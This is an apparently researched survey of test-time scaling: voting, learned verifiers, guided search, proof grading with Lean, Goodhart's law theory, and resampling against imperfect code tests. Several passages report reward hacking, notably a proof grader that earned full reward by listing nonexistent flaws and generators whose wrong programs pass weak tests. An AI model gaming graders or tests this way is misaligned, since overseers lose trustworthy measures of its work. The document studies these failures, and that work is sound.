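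Voting is still hard to beat when it uses the same amount of compute as the alternatives. *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compared it with two methods that use learned scores. On average, those methods beat voting for only one generator, the small Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, by about 1.4%. On tests with few answer choices, the learned scores helped little or made results worse.

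In Cobbe and colleagues' experiment on GSM8K, by contrast, the success rate itself fell after 400 samples, which does show a selector getting worse.

### Scoring the answer or scoring each step

In an earlier experiment at OpenAI, a learned scorer's lead over majority voting kept growing with more samples per problem. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used a fixed generator derived from GPT-4 to draw 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. They compared three selectors: majority voting, a reward model trained to predict whether a solution's final answer was right, and a reward model trained on about 800,000 human labels for individual steps.

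The step model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. If nine steps get 0.99 and one gets 0.2, the score is 0.18, so one doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score. The product also lowers the scores of long solutions, since 30 steps at 0.99 give 0.74 while ten give 0.90.

The reward model trained on individual steps chose best at every number of candidates, and its lead grew as that number increased. It chose a solution with the correct final answer for 78.2% of the problems. The model trained on final answers did only slightly better than voting. Lightman and colleagues graded every selector by final answer, so a chosen solution with faulty reasoning could still count as a success.

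This was a fair comparison of the three selectors but not of the two training methods, because the reward models were trained on different solutions. A smaller experiment removed that difference by using the large step model, in place of human labelers, to grade one set of solutions both step by step and as a whole. At every amount of training data, small reward models trained on the step labels chose better among 500 candidates than those trained on the whole-solution labels. They also beat models trained by checking final answers.

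The choice of solutions to label may matter as much as the kind of label. Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labelers wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly. Best-of-N fails when it selects such a solution. In the smaller experiment, favoring these solutions for labeling made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

The step model also did best on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. Choosing among 100 answers, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained model and 61.3% for voting. On the 45 calculus questions, however, the answer-trained model got 68.9% and voting got 80.0%. A reward model can therefore do worse than a vote over the same answers, though the gap here is only five questions.

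### Scores that discard the right path

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested beam search, in which a learned score also decides which partial solutions to keep. At each step, they kept b partial solutions and generated eight continuations of each. They compared this with plain sampling that produced the same number of finished solutions, using generators and scorers with 7 billion parameters.

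The two scorers are a value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer, and a process reward model, which rates the correctness of each step. The table shows how much higher or lower coverage was, in points, with guided search than with plain sampling on MATH. Level 5 problems are the hardest, and the last column gives results when the training data contained none of them.

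| Scorer | Finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Value model | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

Guided search does better than plain sampling when each method produces one finished solution, but worse when each produces 32. It falls furthest behind on the harder problems, where search should be most useful. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of finished solutions also favors guided search, because it writes eight continuations for each one it keeps and so generates roughly eight times as much text.

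Guided search lost its lead because its coverage, though still growing with b, grew more slowly than plain sampling's. But when Yu and colleagues held b at eight, generating more continuations to choose from stopped improving coverage and in some cases reduced it.

To find the cause, they checked whether failed searches had a valid partial solution available at the step where the search went wrong. They counted a partial solution as valid if at least one of four attempts to finish it on GSM8K, or one of 16 on MATH, reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the value model had discarded every valid path. The test for validity is rough. A lucky guess makes a bad path look valid, and a path that succeeds 2% of the time has a 72% chance of failing all 16 attempts. Neither error seems large enough to overturn such a lopsided result.

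Picking partial solutions at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, preserved at least one valid path 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points more often than selecting without chance. The experiment measured survival at each step, not how many problems the search eventually solved.

Because the table reports coverage, even an exact checker applied to the finished solutions would have solved fewer problems with guided search than with plain sampling at 32 finished solutions. AlphaProof also relies on learned estimates, but it can return to a tactic it passed over earlier, whereas beam search drops paths permanently. Yu and colleagues did not test larger scorers, and they suspect that noisy training data weakened their process reward model. With a better scorer, guided search may stay ahead of plain sampling up to a larger number of solutions.

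### Verification that improves with more samples

A scorer can also use more computation on each candidate. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 answers to a question and then checked each one up to 50 times. In each check, the model rewrote the answer as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, looked for errors, and returned a verdict. The program averaged the verdicts for each answer and kept the answer with the highest average. If the three leading answers scored within 5% of one another and disagreed, the model compared each pair 100 times.

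| Task | Questions | Majority vote | Self-verification | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 92.0% | 93.4% | 99.0% |
| AIME 2024, second exam | 15 | 26.7% | 53.3% | 73.3% |
| Competition problems | 71 | 66.2% | 83.1% | 93.0% |
| Zebra logic puzzles | 46 | 50.0% | 67.4% | 97.8% |
| Spatial reasoning | 45 | 33.3% | 46.7% | 95.6% |
| Olympiad questions | 44 | 25.0% | 22.7% | 45.5% |

Self-verification beat voting on every task in the table except the olympiad questions, whose format did not suit the method. The AIME result is the most striking but also the weakest statistically, because it comes from a single run in which self-verification solved eight questions and voting solved four. Even if self-verification solved every question that voting solved, the two would differ on only four questions, and all four would favor the same method by chance one time in eight. The lead is much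 more convincing on a set of 140 reasoning questions that includes the zebra and spatial ones, where self-verification solved 97 and voting solved 75.

One AIME problem shows how a good scorer can find a rare correct answer. Of the 200 solutions, 124 gave the answer 1 and a single solution gave the correct answer, 601. The correct solution scored 98%, the highest-scoring wrong solution 76%, and the most popular answer 36%.

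Zhao and colleagues also report what they call implicit scaling. On the questions they examined, the scorer's success rate on covered problems, a(N), rose as the pool grew, even though a larger pool contains more wrong answers that the scorer could mistakenly choose. They attribute the rise to a larger pool being more likely to include a right answer that is also carefully written, and therefore easier to verify. In the terms of the invented example, the best score among right answers rose faster than the best score among wrong ones.

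The two studies measured different sets of questions, so this result need not contradict the falling a(N) in Brown and colleagues' data. Zhao and colleagues left out questions that voting answered correctly and questions on which 50 samples would very probably be all right or all wrong. The second exclusion removes questions whose right answers are extremely rare, which are the ones that enter Brown and colleagues' calculation as N grows. Zhao and colleagues also stopped at 200 samples, far fewer than Brown and colleagues' 10,000.

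The scorers differed even more. Brown and colleagues' reward model scored each solution once, while self-verification checked each of 200 AIME answers 50 times, using about 130 million tokens, or about $650, per question. Discarding weak answers after ten checks reduced the cost to about $200, and also switching to the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash as the checker reduced it to $12. Without the pairwise comparisons, self-verification with 50 checks per answer solved 457 MATH problems, three fewer than voting.

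In more recent work too, the scorer determines how long extra samples keep helping. *SWE-World* (2026) compared three learned scorers on SWE-bench Verified, each choosing among up to eight fixes per bug from the same generator. With the scorer that predicts a detailed test report, success rose at every step, from 55.0% with one attempt to 68.2% with eight. The other two reached only 59.4% and 59.6%. One levelled off at about five attempts, and the other fluctuated from three onward. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer-grained scores, repeated evaluation and separate criteria all improve a model's judgments, and that better judgments improve best-of-N results.

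*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combined several weak scorers and fitted curves to predict where each method would level off. On college-level questions from the MMLU benchmark, the fitted ceilings were 99% for coverage, 84% for the combination and 72% for voting. Such ceilings need caution, because on the harder MMLU-Pro the same kind of fit gives voting a ceiling of 100%, which would require the generator's most common answer to be right on every question.

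### Grading proofs written in prose

Prose proofs are a harder test for learned scorers because they may have no final answer to check against an answer key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) trained a model to grade such proofs. Experts scored proofs as 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they had fatal flaws. The model learned to list the problems it found in a proof and predict the experts' score.

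This training let the grader earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while listing flaws that did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader to check whether the listed flaws were real, and used its verdict as part of the reward. The second grader's average rating of the first grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

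They then trained a proof generator against the grader and taught it to grade proofs too. For the hardest problems, the search started with 64 proofs and 64 independent checks of each. The program kept the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of its critiques, and had the model write a revised proof for every pair. It stopped after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passed all 64 checks.

Experts graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. It also solved four from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam it scored 118 of 120 points, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. Its proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems it usually identified real faults in its own proofs. Because the experts' judgment did not depend on the learned grader,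 these results are good evidence that learned grading can support a large search.

The experts saw only the final proofs, so their judgments do not show how success changes with the amount of search. Shao and colleagues do plot scores that rise over up to seven rounds of revision, but those scores come from their own grader. Such proxy scores would also rise if the revisions were only getting better at satisfying the grader.

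Passing 64 checks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the checks come from one model, and an error that it cannot recognize will pass every time. If each check independently missed an error 90% of the time, all 64 would miss it in only about one in 850 cases. Lean's result, by contrast, does not depend on how convincing a proof looks.

Dekoninck and colleagues ran a simpler comparison in which human graders supplied the true score. Standard methods for selecting among several proofs raised the share of correct ones from 26% to 36%, and a method that ranked the proofs raised it to 47%. The graders did not see their usual automatic summaries of possible errors in this experiment, so a model's assessment could not influence both the selection and the grade. Two graders agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that both read, which implies that each is wrong about 5% of the time if their mistakes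 are independent.

### Learned graders and Lean on the same proofs

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) predicts that people and models will keep grading most proofs in natural language until formal tools cover far more of research mathematics. It would therefore be useful to know how much less often a search succeeds when it relies on a learned grader for proofs that Lean could have checked.

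Comparing the best formal and informal systems does not isolate the effect of the scoring method. Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing in prose, solved four times as many PutnamBench problems as Goedel-Prover-V2 did in Lean. But the comparison changed both the generator and the task, because a formal proof must spell out details that a human grader would let a prose proof omit. Formal provers have since solved the whole benchmark.

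Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, come closer to a direct comparison. They had Claude models write each proof in numbered steps, giving every step in both prose and Lean. Lean then checked the formal steps in order. They labeled the prose steps before the first failure as correct, and the failed step and all later ones as incorrect. They used a second model to try to filter out failures caused only by the formal syntax.

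Four frontier models then graded the prose versions of 200 such proofs. Depending on the model, the labels matched those of the Lean-based procedure at every step in 71.7% to 80.3% of the proofs. All four models differed from the Lean-based labels on the same 26 proofs, which could mean that the models share blind spots or that some of the Lean-based labels are mistaken.

The labels may be unreliable. Claude Opus 5 reviewed steps that the procedure had marked as mathematical errors, and it judged 13 of 30 to be sound in each of the two largest categories. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain that most of these were correct steps whose Lean version had failed for formal reasons. Although Lean checks the formal proof exactly, its result is an imperfect guide to whether the accompanying prose is correct. *JURY-RL* (2026) likewise traces most of the errors in its Lean-based verification to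 the processing before Lean runs.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also tested whether Lean-based labels produce a better selector. They trained one 4-billion-parameter grader on their own Lean-based labels and another on the human step labels from Lightman and colleagues. Each grader then chose among the same human-graded proofs of 30 olympiad-level problems. With 16 proofs to choose from, the grader trained on Lean-based labels picked a correct one 35.9% of the time and the one trained on human labels 33.2%, while random choice would have been correct 32.4% of the time.

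Both results are poor. The grader trained on human labels accepted about 79% of all proofs although only about 30% were correct, so its selections were almost random. The other grader's advantage stopped growing after eight proofs, as expected of a scorer that only accepts or rejects. But both graders are small models. On the same proofs, frontier models averaged 81% to 85% accuracy over correct and incorrect proofs, compared with 66% for the better small grader.

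None of these experiments had Lean and a learned grader select from the same pool of proofs. The generator in *LeanPRM* already writes each proof both formally and in prose, so the same method could supply such a pool. Lean would select using the formal versions, the learned grader would select using the prose, and people would grade both selections. The comparison would have to count both the sound arguments that Lean rejects because their formal versions are faulty and the flawed arguments that the learned grader accepts.

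## Predicting gain or harm from the errors in the score

Experiments can show that one scorer's curve flattens and another's falls, but only for the scorers and numbers of candidates that someone has tested. Predicting the curve for a new scorer takes a theory of its errors. The usual starting point is to write

S = R + ε,

where S is a candidate's proxy score, R is its true score and ε is the error. For an exact checker, ε is zero for every candidate with respect to the property it checks. With any other scorer, a candidate can win because R is large or because ε is large, and both reach higher extremes as N grows. Whether the answers keep improving depends on which of the two usually lies behind a very high score.

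### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In one of their examples, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the average disappointment is also 0.85. With ten options, it rises to 1.54.

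Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the one with the highest true value. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as B's does. The errors don't affect which option is B, so B's excess averages zero. A's average excess therefore can't be negative.

The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54, according to a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007). The original paper gave the average disappointment as 0.22.

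The curse is a gap between the estimate and the result, not a decline in the result. When all the options are worth zero, adding more of them tends to raise the winner's estimated value, but its true value stays at zero. Smith and Winkler correct the estimates by combining each one with a prior expectation, which pulls extreme estimates back toward the average. But if all candidates have the same prior and the same spread of errors, this doesn't change their ranking, so best-of-N returns the same answer as before.

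### Forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it. Two of them can occur through selection alone, which is all that best-of-N does.

In regressional Goodhart, a more general form of the optimizer's curse, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates are unlikely to be the best players, although they probably play better than people chosen at random.

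In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches candidates outside the observed range, where the proxy and the goal are related differently. For example, a wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in winds above its design limit. A simple formula fitted to ordinary cases can also be badly wrong at the extremes, because terms too small to notice in the data become large there.

The other two mechanisms involve someone changing the system. In causal Goodhart, an intervention breaks the link between measure and goal, as when a teacher raises grades without anyone learning more. In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the measure, as in the story of people in colonial India breeding cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

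*Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest form to overcome, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because it can set in abruptly.

### Independent normal errors

Suppose the true score R and the error ε are independent standard normal variables, and a candidate's proxy score s is their sum. Since R and ε have the same distribution, each averages s/2 for a given s. The winner's expected true score is therefore half its proxy score.

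| N | Average proxy score of the winner | Average true score | True score with an error-free scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The proxy score overstates quality by a growing amount, but quality keeps rising, so an imperfect score does not by itself imply a decline. Because of the errors, the search needs about 3,000 candidates to reach the quality it would reach with 100 under an error-free scorer.

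If the errors ε and the true scores R have different variances, each extra point of proxy score raises the true score by Var(R)/(Var(R) + Var(ε)) points on average. When the errors have three times the variance of the true scores, that is a quarter of a point. Gao and colleagues derived this formula and pointed out that, under it, the true score never falls as the proxy score rises. Their measured gold scores did fall, so something other than independent normal noise must have affected them.

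### Heavy-tailed errors

An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Extreme errors are then far more common than under a normal curve. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out how different tails affect best-of-N.

Suppose half of a generator's answers are right. Right answers have a true score of 1 and wrong ones 0, and the errors in the score don't depend on whether the answer is right. The table shows how often the kept answer is right for three error distributions. The Laplace distribution has an exactly exponential tail, and Student's t with three degrees of freedom has a heavy tail.

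| N | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 83% | 73% | 73% |
| 100 | 94% | 73% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 73% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 73% | 54% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 73% | 52% |

An answer with score s is either right with an error of s − 1 or wrong with an error of s. The odds that it is right are therefore p(s − 1)/p(s), where p is the density of the errors. With normal errors, the odds are 90 to 1 at a score of 5 and grow without limit as the score rises. With Laplace errors, they are about 2.7 to 1 at every score above 1, which gives the 73% plateau. With Student's t errors, they are 2.2 to 1 at a score of 5 but only 1.08 to 1 at a score of 50, because an error of 50 is almost as common as one of 49. As N grows, the winning scores under t errors get higher and become weaker evidence that an answer is right, so the success rate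 returns to that of a single draw.

The three error distributions in the table also differ in spread, but the shape of the tail causes the decline. Gui and colleagues simulated errors with matched variances and up to 512 candidates. Quality always rose with normal errors, but it fell at every noise level with Student's t errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although the theory predicts an eventual fall.

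Heavy-tailed errors are not enough to cause this if the true scores are heavy-tailed too. The argument that R and ε each average s/2 requires them to be independent and have the same distribution, but not to be normal. If both are equally heavy-tailed, with a finite average, quality rises with the proxy score as steadily as in the normal case. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes similar results, in which optimization stays useful when the goal has the heavier tail and becomes useless or harmful as the error's tail grows heavier by comparison. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) introduced the names "weak" for the useless case and "strong" for the harmful one.

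### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty in reinforcement learning may not limit the damage from errors in the score. If the original generator's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, some other generator has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, so scores above a million have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Raising that probability to 10⁻⁵ adds at least 10 to the average score, with a KL of about 0.0003. The altered generator behaves like the original 99,999 times in 100,000, so if true scores have a light tail, the average true score barely changes. If scores were normally distributed, the same change would require a KL of about five million.

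This proves that such generators exist but doesn't show that training would find one. Kwa and colleagues think that in ordinary training with a KL penalty, the score and KL would more likely both keep growing, which might still improve quality. They also proved that if the errors and true scores are independent and light-tailed, and true scores have no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true score of the best policy without limit.

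Two other theorems in the paper are closer to best-of-N. They describe what happens when someone keeps only candidates with proxy scores above a threshold and then raises the threshold. Both assume that the errors are independent of the true score.

- The average true score returns to the unselected average if the errors have a slightly stronger form of heavy tail and the true score's tail is lighter by more than a factor of t.
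- The average true score grows without limit if the errors' tail shrinks faster than every exponential and true scores have no upper limit.

"Catastrophic" here means only that selecting ends up no better than not selecting. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post about these results, objected that the word should be reserved for outcomes much worse than average.

Best-of-N also avoids the most extreme version of the problem. It can make an output at most N times as likely as before, so raising a probability from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ would take at least 10¹³ draws. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that for a broad class of tails, the proxy score under best-of-N grows no faster than a power of log N. This bound doesn't guarantee quality, because the class includes some heavy tails for which Gui and colleagues'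 theorem predicts that quality returns to the average.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were approximately normally distributed, as were a smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings were too. An automated search for high-scoring strings found none that would raise the average score much. Using the best one in 1% of responses would raise it by less than 0.03 at a KL of 13.35, the KL of best-of-N with about 1.7 million samples.

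### When quality falls below the average

If the errors in the score are independent of quality, best-of-N is at least as good on average as a single draw, whatever the errors' distribution. When every candidate's error and every rival's true score are held fixed, raising one candidate's true score can only help it win. A fall below that average, like that of the invented reward model at 5,000 draws, therefore requires a link between large errors and low quality.

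Given such a link, quality can decline even without heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true scores are standard normal, but only candidates between −1 and 1 receive an error, which is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality. A candidate without an error exceeds a score of 6 about once in a billion draws, while one from the noisy middle does so about once in 800. Candidates with a proxy score of 2 have an average true score of about 0.9, but those with a proxy score of 4 average only about 0.3. At higher scores, practically all candidates come from the noisy middle. The better ones among them need slightly smaller errors to get there, so the average climbs again, but only toward 1, the top of that range. (The paper mistakenly gives the limit as zero.)

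If the worst candidates have the noisiest scores, selecting from too many does harm. Suppose half of all answers are right, and their scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1. Wrong answers' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The scorer ranks a right answer above a wrong one 81% of the time, but success peaks at about 73% with five candidates, then falls to 43% with 100 and 9% with 1,000. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that, when errors are normally distributed, the winner's true score approaches the quality level with the widest spread of errors as the number of candidates, N, grows.

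A rare exploit, like the attractive wrong answers in the invented example, has the same effect. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a generator whose worst output appears 2% of the time but has the highest proxy score. Average quality rises from 0.74 with one draw to 0.81 with ten, but falls to 0.47 with 100.

For answers that are either right or wrong, the outcome of more search can be predicted from the density of right answers' scores divided by the density of wrong answers' scores at the very top of the range. This prediction requires no assumption about independence.

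| Ratio as the score rises | Success as N grows |
|---|---|
| Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |
| Settles at a constant above 1 | Levels off above the single-draw rate |
| Approaches 1 | Returns to the single-draw rate |
| Approaches 0 | Falls toward 0% |

An exact checker belongs in the first row because it never gives a wrong answer the top score. Success may switch between rising and falling as it approaches these limits. Gui and colleagues prove that the best-of-N curve has no more turning points than the curve of average quality against proxy rank. This result corrects and generalizes the claim by Khalaf and colleagues that the best-of-N curve turns at most once.

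Other theoretical work also drops the assumption of independence. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalizes El-Mhamdi and Hoang's distinction. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers an agent that maximizes a proxy over a very large space of outcomes. Unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal, a sufficiently capable agent does worse than one that ignores the proxy. A weaker agent can still benefit from the same kind of proxy, a result the paper calls Goldilocks' Law.

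### Which account fits the measured curves

Independent normal noise explains the early part of many curves, where quality rises more slowly than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues interpret the constant α in their fitted curves this way. A similar model by Aouad and colleagues fits the height of the peak well, but the fall afterward needs a different explanation.

Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments to dependence between the errors and true quality. They found light-tailed scores in the reward models they measured, and they reason that light-tailed errors independent of quality would not cause a decline. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones they measured.

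The shape of the score distribution is weak evidence of whether best-of-N will bring gain or harm. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, and a simple transformation can change the tail without changing the ranking. For example, exponentiating normally distributed scores makes them heavy-tailed, but best-of-N still picks the same answers. Tail measurements matter more for reinforcement learning, which depends on the size of the scores.

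Success rates below that of a single draw are better evidence, because independent errors cannot produce them. Gui and colleagues found such results in a public collection with 32 answers per question, known correctness, and scores from 13 reward models on five tasks, which gives 65 pairs of model and task. In six pairs, all on the programming task MBPP+, right answers were rarer among the top eighth of scores than in the whole pool. For three of the reward models, success fell as soon as there was more than one candidate, with total losses of 17.1, 16.5 and 7.6 points. A fourth peaked at two candidates and lost 5.9 points by 32.

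Dependence therefore best explains these clear failures. A curve that falls from its peak but stays above its starting point fits either explanation. The other 59 combinations showed no such problem at the top of the ranking, so large errors were not generally linked to wrong answers at these budgets.

The link between errors and quality can also depend on the format of the scorer's input. Gui and colleagues had the reward model Tulu-3 8B score the same 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems in several formats. When the model received the question and answer in the usual form, accuracy showed no statistically clear decline as the number of candidates grew. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at four candidates and had dropped by six points at 256. Hiding the question while keeping the usual chat format produced no clear decline, so the missing question alone does not explain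 the drop.

### What a small sample reveals about the tail

A fault confined to the top-scoring fraction δ of candidates affects best-of-N only if at least one of the N draws falls in that fraction, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^N. A fault in the top 1 in 10,000 can therefore change the success rate by at most one percentage point at N = 100, but by up to 63 points at N = 10,000. An experiment with 100 candidates per question would almost certainly not reveal the fault.

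Even a large sample can miss such faults. Suppose someone inspects 16,000 responses, as many as Kwa and colleagues drew for Starling, and finds none that are badly overrated. At 95% confidence, up to about one response in 5,300 could still be badly overrated. At that rate, a search with 5,300 candidates would include at least one badly overrated response 63% of the time.

Gui and colleagues prove that testing any finite pool of candidates cannot rule out a decline in quality with a larger pool. If even a tiny proportion of the score's errors are heavy-tailed and the rest are normally distributed, quality eventually falls back to the average as the pool grows, and a smaller proportion only delays this.

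Within the range of a sample, knowing which answers are right helps predict harm from a larger N far more than knowing the shape of the scores. Gui and colleagues tested how well three measures predicted when a smaller N would have given better results on held-out questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the share of right answers among the top-scoring candidates reached 0.98 and ordinary ranking accuracy reached 0.97. The spread of the top scores, which needs no answer key, reached only 0.36. Only nine of the 130 test cases were failures, too few to show which of the first two measures predicts better. The experiment also used no pools larger than 32 candidates.

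## Resampling when a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers

One HumanEval problem asks for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B, a small open model, wrote a function that also converts each number to an integer, so 2.5 becomes 2. It passed the benchmark's tests because they contain only integers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives this as an example of a false positive. The tests ran correctly but don't cover this error, so running them again would produce the same pass.

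Tests like these usually give only a pass or a fail, so best-of-N has no ranking to use. The usual method is to draw candidates until one passes, which researchers call resampling or rejection sampling.

### The accuracy of accepted answers

Suppose a generator's answers to a problem are right with probability p. Let t be the share of right answers that pass the tests and f the share of wrong answers that pass. On each draw, the chance of getting a right answer that passes is pt, and the chance of getting a wrong answer that passes is (1 − p)f. If the program returns the first answer that passes, that answer is right with probability

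A = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

This formula does not include the number of draws, so drawing more candidates raises the chance that one passes but does not make a passing answer more likely to be right. A single draw passes with probability s = pt + (1 − p)f, so the chance of returning a right answer within N draws is A × (1 − (1 − s)^N). *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that the same formula holds if the program draws all N candidates and picks one of the passing ones at random.

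The table assumes that every right answer passes (t = 1).

| Success rate p | Accuracy A when f = 5% | Average draws until a pass when f = 5% | Accuracy A when f = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 1.9 | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 6.9 | 96% |
| 0.01 | 17% | 17 | 67% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 20 | 17% |

The hardest problem needs 1,000 draws on average to produce a right answer, but the checker accepts an answer after about 20. A developer who tracked only passes would not notice how hard the problem is.

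The formula is simpler when written as odds:

A / (1 − A) = p / (1 − p) × t / f.

If a checker accepts a fraction t of right answers and a fraction f of wrong ones, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f. When f is above zero, rejecting right answers therefore lowers accuracy, because each extra draw is another chance to accept a wrong answer. If 10% of sampled answers are right and f is 5%, lowering t from 100% to 50% lowers the accuracy of accepted answers from 69% to 53%. A proof checker accepts no wrong answers, so rejecting a right one only adds the time needed to draw another.

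Tests are often good for most problems and poor for a few, and putting the average f into the formula then underestimates accuracy. Suppose p = 0.1 on ten problems, the tests for nine of them accept no wrong answers, and the tests for the tenth accept half of the wrong answers. The average f is 5%, for which the formula gives an accuracy of 69%, but the actual average accuracy is 92%. All the errors are on the tenth problem, where more than four in five accepted answers are wrong.

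### Why a limited budget can be best

On any single problem, more draws can only raise the chance of returning a right answer. Limiting the number of draws can still be worthwhile if a wrong answer is worse than no answer and the program doesn't know how hard each problem is.

The table compares two problems, one with p = 0.5 and one with p = 0.001, both with t = 1 and f = 5%. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and returning nothing scores 0. The last column shows how often the answer is right when the first one to pass comes on the final allowed attempt.

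| Attempts allowed | Expected value, easy problem | Expected value, hard problem | Sum | Right among passes on the last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | −0.05 | 0.43 | 87% |
| 4 | 0.86 | −0.18 | 0.68 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.90 | −0.39 | 0.51 | 4% |
| 50 | 0.90 | −0.89 | 0.01 | 2% |
| Unlimited | 0.90 | −0.96 | −0.06 | – |

The sum peaks at four attempts. The program makes a fifth attempt only if the first four have failed, which happens 5% of the time on the easy problem and 81% of the time on the hard one. The fifth attempt therefore raises the expected value of the easy problem by 0.024 and lowers that of the hard one by 0.040.

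If the program could tell the two problems apart, it would sample without limit on the easy one and skip the hard one. If a right answer gains G and a wrong one loses L, a problem is worth attempting when A is above L/(G + L). When G and L are equal, p must be above about 0.048 with these tests. A run of failures is evidence that p is below this threshold.

Whether the decline counts as overoptimization depends on what the true score measures. The expected number of right answers levels off as the budget grows but never falls. A score that also subtracts the damage done by wrong answers peaks and then falls, while the share of problems with a passing answer keeps rising.

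### Experiments on HumanEval and MBPP

Stroebl and colleagues measured these effects on HumanEval and on MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks. They used the original tests as the checker and counted a program as correct only if it also passed the tests in HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which other researchers had made by adding many more tests to each benchmark. They dropped 14 HumanEval problems and 57 MBPP problems because the original and extended tests contradicted each other or the extended tests seemed broken, leaving 150 and 321 problems.

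The models included GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1, Phi-3, Cohere's Command models, Code Llama, Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B and several older code generators. Most models wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem. Command Light, a weak model, wrote 1,000 per HumanEval problem because otherwise too many problems would have had no passing program.

Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models, and the relationship was close to linear across model families. For many of the weaker models, passing programs were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o. These models could never match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy by resampling against those tests, even with unlimited computation. With an exact checker, they could match it given enough attempts, as long as they sometimes solved the problems.

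Most of the effect came from coding problems with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of the 321 MBPP problems, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong.

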